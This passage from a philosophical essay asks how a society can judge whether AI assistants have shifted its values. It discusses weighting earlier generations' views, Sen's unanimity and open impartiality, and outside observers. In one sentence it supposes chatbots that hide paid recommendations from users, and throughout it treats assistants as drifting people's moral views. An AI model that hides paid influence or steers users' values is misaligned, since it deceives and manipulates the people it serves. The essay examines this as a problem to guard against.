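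One might extend this to whole societies. If earlier generations took risks to establish free discussion, people who benefit from it would have some reason to consider what those generations wanted it for. In the drift example, suppose the people living at the sixth step score it at +2 for convenience and the original judges score it at −10. If the original judges have a weight of w, the combined score is

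−10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 12w

which is positive only if w is less than a sixth. The original judges could therefore stop the sixth step with less than a fifth of the total weight.

If that weight depends on closeness to present values, as Pettigrew suggests for a person's selves, it will shrink as the society drifts, so the original judges will have the least influence when they have the most to object to. A weight that depends on past sacrifices wouldn't shrink with drift alone, but people who no longer cared about free discussion might also care less about what earlier generations had sacrificed for it.

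This approach also brings back a fixed point, which can again be a recorded past, but only as one consideration among several. Such a record is limited because earlier people had also adapted to their circumstances, as Nussbaum's women had before the programme began, and never heard the arguments that later changed people's minds. The original judges might have accepted 55% if they had known that people would consult experts on medical ethics and make better decisions. Later people would have to reason about a counterfactual to find out what the earlier people would have thought with better information, though the counterfactual would concern the views of people who had answered surveys and written books.

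### Acting only where the judges agree

The government could also keep only the comparisons on which all the judges agree, as Sen does with different criteria. People who have lived under A and people who have lived under B disagree about those two policies, but both groups rank A and B above C. The government can reject C without deciding which group has the better values. Pettigrew describes a similar approach to people whose own values are imprecise. It represents such a person by many sets of scores, and that person prefers one option to another only if it scores higher in every set.

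But people who have lived under C might disagree, because they may have come to find opposing views so unpleasant that they count each extra position against a policy. Sen notes in the lectures that dominance runs into real difficulty if people sometimes value a thing positively and sometimes negatively. If people under C dislike disagreement enough, they will prefer C, and the government can no longer rank any of the three policies by unanimous agreement. Carroll and colleagues' test, which gives every possible self a veto, has the same weakness.

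The government could exclude people who have lived under C, but it would need a reason other than their disagreement. It might point out that C allows chatbots to hide a quarter of their paid recommendations, so people under C often don't know who is trying to influence them. This reason concerns how people acquired their preferences and doesn't depend on what they would have preferred in a world without AI.

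Requiring agreement also doesn't settle what to do when the judges disagree. At the sixth step, the people living at the time accept the new assistant and the original judges reject it. Support stays at 60% if nothing changes without agreement, but falls to 50% if changes go ahead unless everyone objects. Sen can accept that the two options are unranked, but the company will either release the assistant or not. The default therefore decides the outcome, and people have to defend that default on other grounds, such as whether they could undo the change later.

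Unanimity offers no protection if the original judges are left out, because everyone alive at each step accepts it and all ten steps pass. For unanimity to protect against this, someone outside that group has to be able to object.

### Observers at a distance

Sen thinks those outsiders can be people in other societies. In *Closed and Open Impartiality*, a chapter of *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he distinguishes procedures that consult only members of the society in question from procedures that also consult people elsewhere. He considers Rawls's original position closed, and he prefers open procedures because members of a group can share a prejudice that none of them notices. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) replies that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. If so, followers of Rawls can consult outsiders too.

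Sen takes his model from Adam Smith, who held that people can judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. One of Smith's examples is the killing of unwanted infants in ancient Greece. Long custom had made the practice seem so normal that even philosophers in Athens defended it. People from places without the practice would have seen it differently.

But an imagined spectator may share the prejudices of the people who imagine it. *The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) argues that the spectator is fundamentally a product of socialisation and passes on conventional moral norms, so it can't do what Sen wants. In the drift example, people at the tenth step would probably imagine a spectator who found 50% normal. Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, defends Smith by pointing out that socialisation includes contact with outsiders,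 which can lead people to revise their moral judgements.

Sen's own version is less exposed to this objection. As Bréban and Gilardone (2020) explain, Smith's spectator is an abstract observer who helps individuals to judge themselves, while Sen's represents real observers who take part in public discussion. Real observers can raise objections that nobody in the society would have imagined. If support in a neighbouring country had stayed at 68%, people there might ask why so many of their neighbours now leave moral questions to a machine. Their neighbours would then have to think of an answer, which might be a good one.

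Widespread AI makes such observers harder to find, because the same few assistants may be popular everywhere. If support in the neighbouring country had fallen from 68% to 49% over the same ten years, its people would probably see nothing odd. Distance would then matter less than whether the observers had escaped the influence, though they wouldn't need to have avoided AI altogether. People whose assistant set out opposing arguments could notice what had happened to people whose assistant gave verdicts, and the second group might notice something about the first.

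Living observers aren't a fixed reference point, because their values can change too. That helps if they are learning from each other, but people in two countries could also drift in the same direction and keep reassuring each other. Adding observers from the past can protect against this. Suppose every popular assistant encouraged the bereaved to move on quickly, and people everywhere came to think that long mourning was unhealthy. Old letters, religious customs and surveys would still show that many people once saw it as a duty or a comfort.

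The recorded past is less help with new questions. No earlier generation considered whether a widow should keep talking to a chatbot that imitates her husband. If everyone alive had grown up with such chatbots, people who doubted their own judgement would have to imagine how someone without that upbringing might react. Imagining a less influenced judge of one practice requires much less than working out what a whole society would have valued if nobody had built AI.
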